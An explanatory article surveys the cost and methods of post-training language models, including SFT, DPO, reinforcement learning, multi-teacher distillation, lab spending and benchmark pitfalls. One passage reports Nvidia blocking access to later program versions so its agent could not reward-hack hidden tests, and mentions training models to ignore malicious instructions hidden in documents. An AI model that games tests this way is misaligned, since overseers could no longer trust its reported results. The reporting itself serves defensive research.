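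For a new base model, Lambert recommends trying ten learning rates over a wide range, then searching again in the best part of that range and repeating the best settings with several seeds. Ten SFT runs would cost less than $4,000 for the 8B Tülu 3 and about $180,000 for the 32B Olmo 3. Ai2 therefore worked out most of the Olmo recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and made few changes for the 32B model.

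Ai2 also saved compute when choosing its data. The full reasoning set has about 2.25 million examples, but Ai2 began its experiments with a mix of only 100,000. It added up to 100,000 examples from one source at a time and checked which scores changed. Most sources helped on at least one benchmark, so it kept at least part of each.

Many experiments fail. While developing Tülu 3, Ai2 made three sets of preference pairs, for mathematics, code and precise instructions. The mathematics and code sets didn't improve even the skills they were meant to teach. Ai2 also tried SFT on the best of several answers to each request, as Meta had done for Llama 3. This gave little improvement for the compute it used, partly because the publicly available judge models struggled to pick the best answer.

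Ai2 also spent time tracking down a software error that made its models score lower than models trained on the same data with other software. Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library averaged the loss incorrectly when it split a batch into parts to save memory. For example, if one answer has 100 tokens and another has 900, every token should count equally. When the answers were processed separately, each answer's average counted for half, so a token in the short answer had nine times the weight of a token in the long one. Ai2 fixed this by adding up the losses instead of averaging them, then had to search for a new learning rate.

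Lambert suggests catching this kind of mistake early and cheaply by testing the model's general knowledge, for example with MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Post-training normally has little effect on the score, so if it falls by 10 to 20 points, something in the set-up is probably broken, and the lab can stop before it spends more.

Evaluation used 10% to 20% of the compute while Ai2 was developing the 7B reasoning recipe, because a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens to answer a single question.

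In an earlier study of models with simpler post-training, development took about half the compute. Morrison and colleagues say the share rose to 82% because there are more stages, each with its own data, settings and failures. A lab with 256 H100s would need more than nine months to repeat all of Olmo 3's post-training work, even if it kept every GPU busy. With Ai2's 1,024 GPUs, the same work would take about ten weeks.

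### One researcher and eight GPUs

Someone who follows a published recipe can skip much of this development. In *From Base to Reasoning Model*, Siri describes how one researcher at the start-up Pluralis took a small Llama 3.2 base model through midtraining, SFT, preference training and RLVR in "a matter of weeks" on a single server with eight 40-gigabyte A100s. The article's introduction mentions a 3-billion-parameter model, but its account of the experiments refers to the 1-billion-parameter version.

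Siri doesn't give a cost, but the token counts allow an estimate. Midtraining covered 35 billion tokens four times. For a model with a billion parameters, that takes 8.4 × 10^20 operations, or about ten days on eight A100s at 40% of their peak speed. SFT would take less than a day. Reinforcement learning took longer than the other three stages combined, so the whole project needed at least three weeks, or about 4,000 GPU-hours. That comes to roughly $5,000 at the $1.30 an hour Huynh assumes for an A100.

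By this estimate, the Pluralis model cost about three times as much as the final runs of the 8B Tülu 3, despite being an eighth of the size. Tülu 3 had no midtraining stage, and its SFT examples were mostly short. The number of training tokens can therefore affect a recipe's cost as much as model size does.

Midtraining raised the small model's accuracy on school mathematics from about 2% to 34%. SFT hardly changed that score but raised the share of precise instructions the model followed from 15% to 46%. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems then raised the mathematics score from 37% to 72%. It barely improved the model's performance on instructions or science questions, which Siri had not rewarded.

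The memory of Siri's eight older GPUs limited preference training. To make room for DPO's reference model, Siri cut the maximum length of an example from about 24,000 tokens to 8,000, which meant removing the long reasoning examples. The model's score on graduate-level science questions fell from 27% to 21% when it reasoned before answering, and Siri suspects that removing those examples caused the drop. Ai2 had the same memory problem with the 70B Tülu 3, so it calculated the reference model's probabilities for all the examples beforehand and stored them. Only one model then had to be in memory during training. The same method might have let Siri keep some of the longer examples.

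### What each project got from others

Siri saved mainly on development, by taking its recipe and nearly all its data from SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face published with its training sets and settings. Siri still had to tune reinforcement learning to fit the GPUs' memory, and tested three versions of the algorithm, but didn't have to determine the data mix or the order of the stages.

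Hugging Face's own final runs after pretraining were probably cheap as well. If it trained SmolLM3 on the same 140 billion tokens of midtraining data, that stage would have taken 1,750 H100-hours by the rule of thumb, or $3,500, and SFT would add a few hundred dollars. Ettinger and colleagues note that SmolLM3 had no reinforcement learning stage, the stage that made Olmo 3 Think so expensive. Unlike Siri, however, Hugging Face had to pay for its own experiments.

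Meta's release of Llama 3.1 spared independent labs the much larger expense of pretraining. The largest versions of Nous Research's Hermes 3 and Ai2's Tülu 3 both started from its 405-billion-parameter base model. Pretraining the 32B Olmo 3 on about 6 trillion tokens took 1.05 million GPU-hours. At the same efficiency, pretraining a 405-billion-parameter model on that much text would take about 13 million GPU-hours and cost $27 million, over a thousand times as much as Ai2 spent on RLVR for the 405B Tülu 3.

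Ai2 trained its own base model for Olmo 3 but used some existing data for post-training. About 42% of the examples in the 32B model's reasoning SFT came from an extended version of OpenThoughts3, with answers generated by Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Another 105,000 came from SYNTHETIC-2, which Prime Intellect had already checked for correctness. Ai2 used DeepSeek's R1 to generate the reasoning for the chat and safety examples. Ai2's accounts include the computing time for the answers it generated itself, but not what Alibaba and DeepSeek spent training the models that produced them.

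## How large labs post-train, and what they spend

Ai2 trained Olmo 3 with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Most of the large labs that published a recipe in 2026 instead train several specialist models in parallel, for example one each for mathematics, programming and web search, and then train a single model to match each specialist in that specialist's subject. They usually combine the specialists with multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), which Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, introduced with MiMo-V2-Flash in January 2026.

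### Why labs train specialists

A reinforcement learning run that covers every subject tends to improve some skills at the expense of others, which the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) calls a "see-saw" effect. Nvidia had a related problem with Nemotron 3 Ultra, its 550-billion-parameter model of June 2026. As Nvidia added more kinds of task, each batch had fewer examples of each kind, so the model learned less about each subject per step. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia kept one general run and then trained more than ten specialist models.

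Nvidia trained its software engineering specialist with SFT on examples of agents at work, then with reinforcement learning, first on single steps and later on whole tasks. In a whole task, the model had up to 200 turns to fix a program, and hidden tests determined whether it had succeeded. To prevent reward hacking, Nvidia deleted all later versions of the program from the test machine and blocked commands that could download them. Other specialists learned to produce spreadsheets and reports, to decline to answer when unsure, or to ignore malicious instructions hidden in a document.

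The amount of training data varies widely. For competitive programming, Nvidia removed every problem that its general reasoning specialist solved in all eight attempts, then trained that model on the remaining 3,500. This raised its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, by 2.4 points. Xiaomi trained its programming agent on about 120,000 tasks, using a cluster that could run more than 10,000 test environments at once.

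### One step of multi-teacher distillation

The model that the lab will release is the student, and the specialists are its teachers. Each training step has four parts:

1. The training program takes a prompt from one subject, such as a bug to fix.
2. The student writes an answer.
3. The teacher for that subject reads the answer and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. It writes nothing itself.
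4. The program makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one.

"On-policy" means the student trains on text it generates. In ordinary distillation, the student imitates answers the teacher wrote, so its training includes no examples of the teacher recovering from the student's mistakes.

For each token that the student writes, the training signal is

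signal = log(p_teacher / p_student)

where each p is the probability that the model gives to that token. Suppose a programming agent has found a likely bug, and its next word can be "edit", "test" or "stop". The student leans towards editing the program straight away, while the teacher would usually run a test first.

| Next word | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Signal if the student writes it |
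|---|---|---|---|
| edit | 0.5 | 0.1 | −1.61 |
| test | 0.4 | 0.8 | +0.69 |
| stop | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

If the student writes "edit", the log-ratio of the student's probability for that word to the teacher's is log(0.5 / 0.1) = 1.61. Training uses this as a penalty, which makes "edit" less likely in that situation. The signal shrinks to zero as the two models' probabilities converge.

The average penalty, weighted by how often the student chooses each word, is 0.5 × 1.61 − 0.4 × 0.69 = 0.53. This average is the reverse KL divergence, the quantity that the student minimises:

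reverse KL = Σ p_student × log(p_student / p_teacher)

The sum covers every token in the vocabulary. The reverse KL weights each token's term by the student's probability, so it mainly corrects what the student already tends to do. The forward KL uses the teacher's probabilities instead, which pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might do. SFT on a teacher's answers amounts to minimizing the forward KL.

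A teacher model gives much more detailed feedback than a program that checks the final answer. An attempt of 10,000 tokens yields 10,000 signals instead of one, and the student can learn even if every attempt at the problem fails. MOPD also doesn't need to compare a group of attempts. Nvidia used 1,024 prompts per batch with one attempt at each, and found no benefit from more. Its general reinforcement learning run used 16 attempts per prompt, or 8,192 attempts per batch.

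Scoring an answer takes 2 operations per parameter for each token, the same as for DPO's reference model. Xiaomi also adds the ordinary reward for a correct answer to the teacher's signal, so that training can improve the student beyond the teacher where the teacher is wrong.

### One token or the whole vocabulary

Xiaomi and Nvidia use only the probability of the token the student generated. The result is right on average but noisy. For example, one draw from the table above gives −1.61 and another gives +0.69. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that this noise often made training unstable. DeepSeek therefore calculates the full sum over its vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens.

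The full sum takes a lot of memory. At 2 bytes per number, one teacher's probabilities for a million-token text would fill 256 gigabytes. DeepSeek instead stores the inputs to the teacher's last layer and recalculates the probabilities from them when needed. For a teacher the size of V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, these inputs are 7,168 numbers per token, or 14 gigabytes for the same text. The teachers are also large. Even at 4 bits per parameter, a model with V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters needs 800 gigabytes, the memory of ten H100s. DeepSeek keeps its teachers in central storage and loads each one in turn.

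Nvidia also tried matching the full vocabulary, but it didn't help in preliminary experiments and consistently did worse on some agent tests. The researchers suspect that a teacher's probabilities become unreliable when it reads text it would never have written, so matching all of them adds noise. The two labs used different models, teachers and software, so either choice may be right for the lab that made it. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes a compromise that uses fewer resources, developed for an engineering model. The developers keep the teacher's 32 most likely tokens, combine all the others into one category, and use the forward KL.

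### How much the student keeps

Nvidia measures the result as the share of a teacher's lead that the student makes up:

share kept = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

The table gives Nvidia's figures for Nemotron and applies the same formula to Xiaomi's scores for MiMo.

| Model and test | Student before | Teacher | Student after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo, competition mathematics (HMMT) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 | 132% |
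| MiMo, fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 | 88% |
| MiMo, web research (BrowseComp) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 | 32% |
| Nemotron, command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 44.5 | 50.0 | 54.0 | 173% |
| Nemotron, fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 65.8 | 72.5 | 71.7 | 88% |
| Nemotron, office work (GDPval) | 28.9 | 49.5 | 46.7 | 86% |
| Nemotron, web research (BrowseComp) | 31.0 | 51.0 | 44.4 | 67% |
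| Nemotron, hard academic questions (HLE) | 25.6 | 32.1 | 26.7 | 17% |

Percentages above 100 mean the student overtook its teacher. Nvidia thinks skills from one subject can help in another, since Nemotron beat its command-line teacher mainly on data science tasks, which resemble office work. But when the teacher's lead is small, random variation of a point or two can change the percentage a lot. Nemotron scored 117% on a test of long conversations, for example, where the teacher's lead was only 3 points.

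The student keeps much less of the teacher's lead when the teacher learned something from data that the student has never seen. Nvidia's general reasoning teacher first trained on 40 billion tokens of new SFT data, most of it reasoning that DeepSeek's V4-Pro had written. The student rarely wrote anything that needed this extra knowledge, so the teacher had few chances to pass it on. MiMo's results fit this explanation. On the six tests where the best teacher came from reinforcement learning, the student kept between 88% and 132% of the teacher's lead. On web research, where the best teacher came from SFT, it kept 32%.

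Nvidia partly solved this with a warm-up, a very short round of SFT on the teachers' own training data before distillation. It raised the final score for office work from 35.3 to 46.7 and for web research from 33.0 to 44.4. On hard academic questions it made almost no difference, 26.7 against 26.3. The comparison doesn't include scores from straight after the warm-up, so some of the gain may come from the SFT rather than from better distillation.

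Timbers suggests teaching the student in stages. He recalls a study in which the student learned first from a version of a specialist saved a quarter of the way through the specialist's training, then from a later version, and so on, because the fully trained specialist was too different from the student for it to learn from. Nvidia did something similar by distilling twice, using some new teachers in the second round that started from the result of the first. The first round raised the average score on Nvidia's eleven tests by 8.1 points and the second by 1.2.

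*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that Nvidia also capped the penalty for a token at 0.22 in the second round. Without the cap, a token to which the teacher gives almost no probability can incur an enormous penalty. In the example above, the cap would reduce the penalty for "edit" from 1.61 to at most 0.22.

It is less certain that MOPD works better than running SFT on the specialists' answers. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) compared four methods on small models. When the teachers started from the same model as the student, the shares of the teachers' gains that the four methods recovered were within about 5 percentage points of each other. On-policy distillation preserved unrelated skills better than SFT by 1.1 points. When an 8-billion-parameter teacher taught a 1.7-billion-parameter student, the student recovered more of the new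 skill with SFT but lost more of its other skills. Large labs have many skills to protect, which may be why they prefer MOPD, but nobody has published the same comparison on a model of Nemotron's size.

### Other ways to combine skills

| Model (2026) | Specialists | How the lab combined the skills |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, January | About 6 | MOPD, plus rewards for correct answers |
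| Z.ai's GLM-5, February | None described | Reinforcement learning in sequence, with distillation from earlier versions |
| DeepSeek V4, April | More than 10 | MOPD over the full vocabulary |
| Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, June | More than 10 | Two rounds of MOPD |
| Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, June | 3 | SFT on the specialists' answers, then reinforcement learning |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3, July | 9 | MOPD |

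Microsoft's recipe is closer to DeepSeek's R1 than to V4. Microsoft trained three specialist models, one for mathematics and science, one for programming and tools, and one for helpfulness and safety. After SFT combined them, a final round of reinforcement learning improved safety and style and reduced unnecessary refusals, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Microsoft strikes out on its own*.

Microsoft also avoided other companies' models. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) argues that a model that imitates another is quicker to build but harder to keep improving. Microsoft's model learned to reason through reinforcement learning, without training on another model's reasoning. Nvidia could afford almost any amount of computing power, yet much of Nemotron 3 Ultra's SFT data consists of answers from open-weight models by DeepSeek, MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI.

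Z.ai trained GLM-5 on reasoning, then on agent tasks, then on general requests. Each stage can weaken what the model learned before, so Z.ai used distillation from earlier versions of the model to restore it. *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a general form of this method, in which the teacher for each prompt is the version that had just finished training on that subject. Because the teachers are earlier versions of the student, they should differ from it less than specialist models trained by separate teams do. But the stages have to run one after another, which takes longer than training specialists in parallel.

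Moonshot changed its method within about six months. Its January 2026 report on Kimi K2.5 doesn't mention MOPD, but for Kimi K3 it trained specialists in general, agent and programming tasks, each at three levels of reasoning effort, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Moonshot created 51.2 million isolated test computers while training and evaluating K3. Some smaller models use specialists too, such as Micius-Flash, which had four teachers.

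### How the organisation shapes the recipe

Lambert and Timbers argue that how a lab organizes its staff partly determines its recipe. Every subject needs people to collect tasks, write checkers, examine attempts and decide when to stop. If all the subjects share one run, the teams have to wait for one another, and one team's change can spoil another's results. Training a separate specialist for each subject avoids both problems. Lambert says in Interconnects that modern post-training therefore involves "wrangling an org chart". Papers rarely mention this, but he considers it a major reason why open recipes differ so much from industrial ones.

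Nvidia's experience supports the argument and also shows a drawback of dividing the work. Its teams developed the student and many of the teachers at the same time but on different SFT data. The resulting models reasoned so differently that distillation worked badly until Nvidia added the warm-up. Giving every team the same SFT stage might have prevented this, but each team would have had to wait for that stage and accept its compromises.

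Staff size can't explain everything, though. Nvidia used MOPD for Nemotron 3.5 Super but not for the smaller Lightning model released with it. Lambert himself doubts that the more elaborate recipe would have helped Olmo 3 much at 7 and 32 billion parameters. He also warns that labs choose what to describe, so their recipes may be more alike than the published descriptions suggest.

A small team could write the software for MOPD fairly easily. Timbers, who discussed adding it to Ai2's system, says it takes only a few changes to an existing reinforcement learning program. Obtaining the teachers is much harder. If each of ten specialist teachers used as many GPU-hours as the reinforcement learning that Ai2 reports for Olmo 3 Think 32B, together they would take 959,000 GPU-hours and cost $1.9 million at $2 per GPU-hour. This doesn't include failed experiments, or the tasks and checkers for ten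 subjects.

The systems around the model also take years of engineering. DeepSeek runs hundreds of thousands of isolated test computers at once, and its scheduler can interrupt any job when a more urgent one needs the chips. If interrupted answers had to start over, short answers would be more likely to finish, and the model would gradually learn to write shorter ones. DeepSeek therefore saves every token as the model writes it and resumes each answer where it stopped.

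Published details don't always help. According to Timbers, the reports on Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 both recommend changing the randomness of the model's answers during training, but one recommends lowering it and the other raising it. Each may be right for its own model. Lambert says he can't give a lab useful advice unless he spends about twenty hours a week on the details of its recipe.

A new team can reasonably start with something simpler. Timbers, who has often seen projects fail because they changed too many things at once, praises Microsoft for choosing a conservative recipe and carrying it out well. Ai2 made a similar choice when it added reasoning to the Tülu 3 recipe instead of rebuilding R1's. Lambert thinks this was easier but left less room for improvement. He would like Nvidia to publish its teacher models so that academic groups could study how to combine specialists without paying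 to train them.

### What the large labs spend

Large labs spend most of their research compute on work that never becomes part of a released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share that went to final runs at three companies:

| Company | Period | Research compute | Share for final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
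| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |

The two Chinese companies published their research compute when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the models' sizes, the likely efficiency of the chips and rental prices, so the last two columns are uncertain. MiniMax's share is higher partly because it includes a video model, Hailuo. Without Hailuo's final runs, the share would be about 12%, although that still includes research on Hailuo.

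A company that follows others can skip some experiments, so it should be able to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Ai2's 17.8% for Olmo 3 falls within the same range, although it is a share of GPU-hours, not dollars.

These figures combine pretraining with post-training. Ai2 is one of the few developers to have published the split, and post-training took 21% of its GPU-hours. The figures for large labs are mostly guesses, such as Lambert's estimate that Meta spent over $50 million post-training Llama 3.1 in 2024, before developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning. Ai2 spent $3.6 million on post-training compute for Olmo 3, which suggests that even a modest attempt to build a full post-training recipe now costs millions.

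Computing time for a large model's final SFT run is cheap compared with pretraining. Nemotron 3 Ultra uses 55 billion parameters per token, and its general SFT covered about 70 billion tokens. At 6 operations per parameter per token, that takes 16,000 H100-hours, or $44,000 at the October 2026 price, though such long examples also need extra computation for attention. Pretraining on 20 trillion tokens would cost $12.6 million at the same rate. For distillation, Nvidia used 128 machines to train Nemotron 3.5 Super. If each machine had the usual four GB200 processors, renting them all would cost about $67,000 a day at the median November price for the newest chips.

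Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including about $4.1 billion on research compute, $2.7 billion on running models for customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. These figures come from press reports of the company's projections in December 2025, not from published accounts. Research compute was 42% of Anthropic's spending, compared with 59% at Z.ai in the first half of 2025 and 45% at MiniMax in the first nine months. MiniMax's share was similar to Anthropic's even though Anthropic spent about 23 times as much a year.

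If Anthropic's share for final runs was also between 10% and 23%, those runs cost between $410 million and $940 million. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens, using 49 billion parameters for each token. That took about 10^25 operations, which would cost about $18 million at the October price. Anthropic's final runs could therefore have been much larger than DeepSeek's, or there could have been many more of them.

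OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading models, the number of specialists they train, the amount of human data they buy for each model, or the compute they use for each stage. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether these labs use MOPD. Lambert has tried to get labs to say how they divide compute between pretraining and post-training, and found it one of the hardest things to learn. Competitors could use that information to infer where a lab expects progress or thinks it is behind.

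## Testing the result and comparing quality

Large labs publish so little about their post-training that outsiders have to judge it mainly by testing the finished models. Small groups publish more, but their results are just as easy to misread, because a model can do well in a comparison without being better at the work its users need.

### Imitations of ChatGPT

In early 2023, many developers of open models believed they had nearly caught up with OpenAI. Alpaca had tied with text-davinci-003 in a small comparison, and the developers of Vicuna, another imitation model, estimated its quality at 90% of ChatGPT's. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this belief in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*.

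"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" collected about 50,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 from Discord servers. It trained GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion on up to 150 million tokens of this material. About 70 paid raters then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new requests, without knowing which was which.

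The raters judged about 70% of the imitation models' answers at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge, programming and problem solving, the imitation models did no better than the original LLaMA, and sometimes worse. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31%.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
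|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 factual questions and answers written by ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

The raters were responding largely to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did the same 13% of the time before training and 81% after. A second answer from ChatGPT also used a list 83% of the time. The share of LLaMA's answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the trained model explained the difference between two algorithms with the same overview, list and summary as ChatGPT, but its explanation was completely wrong. Few raters would have noticed, because they were not specialists and had little time for each answer.

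The study is weaker evidence against distillation in general. Its 6,000 targeted examples closed 36% of the 7B model's gap to ChatGPT on Natural Questions and 64% of the 13B model's. Later projects used far more data and focused on subjects where a program can check the answers. For example, DeepSeek's 800,000 examples made Qwen models much better at mathematics. Gudibande and colleagues also found that a larger base model helped much more than extra imitation data, which is consistent with the later results.

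### Judges that prefer long answers

Replacing human raters with a stronger model doesn't solve the problem. In Gudibande and colleagues' study, GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern as human ratings. Model judges also favour long answers, so a developer can raise a model's score by making its answers longer.

AlpacaEval 2.0 has a length-controlled score that corrects for differences in answer length. It uses the judge's past choices to estimate how often a model would have won if both answers had been equally long. The correction doesn't cover tone, headings or misplaced confidence. A model's score can also still move in the opposite direction from its other abilities. DPO raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think from 69.1 to 78.6 on this test, and the long reinforcement learning run that produced Olmo 3.1 brought it back to 69.1. Over the same run, its score on AIME 2025 rose from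 70.7% to 78.1%.

A small team that uses a model judge can check for the worst biases with little effort. The team can count how often the judge picks the longer answer, and show it each pair in both orders, because judges often favour whichever answer comes first. Comparing the judge's verdicts with a few dozen from someone who knows the subject would show whether the judge misses factual errors.

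### Leaked questions and unequal conditions

A model that has seen the test questions in training may score well from memory. This may be one reason training with random rewards appeared to improve Qwen2.5-Math. To keep test questions out of Olmo 3's post-training data, Ai2 split each question into overlapping runs of eight words and removed any training example that contained at least half of a question's runs. It made exceptions for common phrases and strings of mathematical symbols, which often match by accident.

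This method can miss a reworded or translated question, and a fine-tuner who starts from someone else's model usually can't search its pretraining data, so new tests are a useful check. Qwen 3 32B scored 80.8% on AIME 2024 but 70.9% on AIME 2025, while Olmo 3.1 Think scored 80.6% and 78.1%. Leaked questions from 2024 could explain part of Qwen's drop, but the 2025 exam may also have been harder. The 2025 exam was also less new to Olmo, which Ai2 finished much later, than to Qwen 3, which came out within three months of the exam.

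Scores from different reports often can't be compared. Ai2 measured Qwen 3 32B at 90.2% on version 3 of LiveCodeBench, while Alibaba's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives it 60.6% on version 6. Scores also depend on whether the model reasons before answering. In Alibaba's report, Qwen 3 32B scores 72.9% on AIME 2025 with reasoning and 20.2% without it.

The limit on answer length can affect scores even when the questions and the mode are the same. Alibaba measured Qwen3-VL 32B Thinking, a related model that also accepts images, at 83.7% on AIME 2025. Ai2 measured it at 78.8%, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge that some models would probably score higher with a longer limit, although other differences in the set-up may have contributed to the gap. Olmo 3.1 Think is almost level with Qwen3-VL by Ai2's measurement and more than five points behind by Alibaba's.

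The test itself may also be poor. In October 2026, Epoch AI published reviews of eight benchmarks. It verified one, judged three flawed and could not find enough information to assess the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

### How much scores vary by chance

Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so repeating a test gives a slightly different score. Ettinger and colleagues ran each test three times on 14 models and calculated the standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically fall from their average:

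| Test | What it covers | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 1.5 |
| AlpacaEval | General requests, with a model judge | 1.2 |
| IFEval | Precise instructions | 0.9 |
| AIME 2024, average of 32 attempts | Competition mathematics | 0.5 |
| MMLU | A broad multiple-choice exam | 0.2 |

The difference between two single runs varies √2 times as much as either run alone. On GPQA its standard deviation is 2.1 points, so two equally good models will differ by more than 4 points about one time in twenty. Olmo 3.1 Think scores 57.5% in one of the paper's tables and 56.7% in another. The tables also give K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model, scores of 85.3% and 68.7% on IFEval. That gap is too large to be chance and suggests a change in the set-up or an error.

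AIME has only 30 problems, so a model's score on a single attempt depends partly on luck. If a model had a 78% chance of solving each problem, that score would have a standard deviation of 7.6 points. Averaging 32 attempts removes most of this variation, but a different set of 30 problems could still give a different result.

The same arithmetic applies to a hobbyist whose new model wins 60% of 50 comparisons with the old one. The standard error is 7 points, so the result could easily be luck. With 400 comparisons, the standard error falls to 2.5 points, and a 60% win rate would be convincing. These standard errors don't include the variation between training runs, which moved the average score of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 by up to 2.6 points.

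### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, avoids leaked questions by letting visitors write their own. Each visitor sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, on a scale where a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. By 2025 the ranking had become one of the best-known measures of a model's quality.

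*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of 2 million votes on 243 models. It found that Meta tested 27 unreleased versions on the site just before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested ten in early 2025. Developers could try many versions and publish only the best one's score. No academic lab seemed to be doing this.

Picking the highest of several scores inflates the result, because every measured score includes some luck. If ten versions are equally good, the highest score will on average be 1.5 standard errors too high, and with 27 versions about 2. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of about 20 points either way. If that is the usual 95% range, the standard error is about 10, and the best of 27 identical versions would gain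 about 20 points by luck.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the error margins of the scores 1052 and 1069 overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who picks the highest score benefits from this noise. LMArena's stronger objection is that visitors keep voting after a model's release, so the part of its score due to luck shrinks. LMArena calculates that the advantage is only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, enough to win 51.6% of comparisons instead of half.

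Singh and colleagues' simulation produced a much larger advantage, but they report it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena points out that the result depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose.

Real versions of a model differ, and the advantage from choosing a better one doesn't fade. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. However, the version that voters like most may not be the best for other purposes. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training set from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test of similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a model judge, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model would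 have gained if judged by real voters.

The two sides also argued over how much of the site's data goes to developers of open models, though their figures are close. LMArena puts the share at 40.9%, while the paper gives 8.9% for fully open models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, a total of 38.6%. LMArena criticises the researchers for a figure of 8.8%, which is close to the paper's share for fully open models alone. OpenAI and Google each received about 20% of the data.

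Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, while LMArena has a reputation to protect. LMArena's May 2025 policy includes some of the researchers' suggestions. If a developer has tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena now marks the released model's score as provisional until the model has received 2,000 new votes. The site also lists retired models and publishes the votes behind the ranking. Developers can still withdraw an unreleased version without revealing its score, which is the practice Singh and colleagues most wanted to end.

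### Olmo 3.1 and Qwen 3

Ai2's tests of Olmo 3.1 Think and Qwen 3 32B avoid several of these problems. They compare an independent lab's model with a large lab's model of the same size, using the same questions and settings. But Ai2 chose the tests and developed Olmo with most of them in mind.

| Test | Olmo 3 after SFT | After DPO | Olmo 3.1 Think | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, mathematics | 66.2 | 70.7 | 78.1 | 70.9 |
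| IFBench, precise instructions | 37.0 | 34.4 | 68.1 | 37.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v3, programming | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| ZebraLogic, logic puzzles | 70.5 | 74.5 | 80.1 | 88.3 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 55.7 | 57.6 | 57.5 | 67.3 |
| MMLU, broad exam | 85.3 | 85.2 | 86.4 | 88.8 |

Across all sixteen of Ai2's tests, Olmo averages 75.9 and Qwen 75.1. Without IFBench, where Olmo leads by 31 points, Qwen averages 77.6 and Olmo 76.5. Ai2 researchers created both IFBench and some of the instructions used to train Olmo, so Olmo's lead on that test mostly shows how much reinforcement learning can improve a skill that a program can check.

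The scores after each stage help separate the effects of post-training from those of the base model. Reinforcement learning accounts for all of Olmo's lead on IFBench and most of its lead in mathematics. DPO and reinforcement learning together barely changed its GPQA and MMLU scores, so those scores probably depend more on pretraining.

Alibaba hasn't published the base version of Qwen 3 32B, but Ai2 could compare the smaller base models, Olmo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. Olmo trailed by 12.5 points in mathematics, 15.4 in programming and 17 on the science part of MMLU. After both labs' post-training, Olmo was 3.2 points behind on AIME 2025, 11 on LiveCodeBench and 11.5 on GPQA. The tests before and after post-training differ, but the results suggest good post-training can make up for a weaker base model much more easily in mathematics than in science.

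Qwen's advantage comes only partly from its base models. Ettinger and colleagues think the 7B Olmo trails on knowledge mainly because Alibaba trained its small models on the outputs of its largest one. Ai2 pretrained Olmo on about a sixth as many tokens as Alibaba used for Qwen 3, which makes the close overall result more impressive.

### The same base model in different hands

A fairer test of post-training compares models that different developers made from the same starting model. The next table shows two such pairs from Ai2's tests. In one pair, Alibaba and DeepSeek each post-trained Qwen2.5 32B. The other pair, OpenThinker3 and Nvidia's OpenReasoning Nemotron, started from Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B. OpenThinker3 is the main model from the academic OpenThoughts project.

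| Test | 32B, Alibaba | 32B, DeepSeek | 7B, OpenThoughts | 7B, Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
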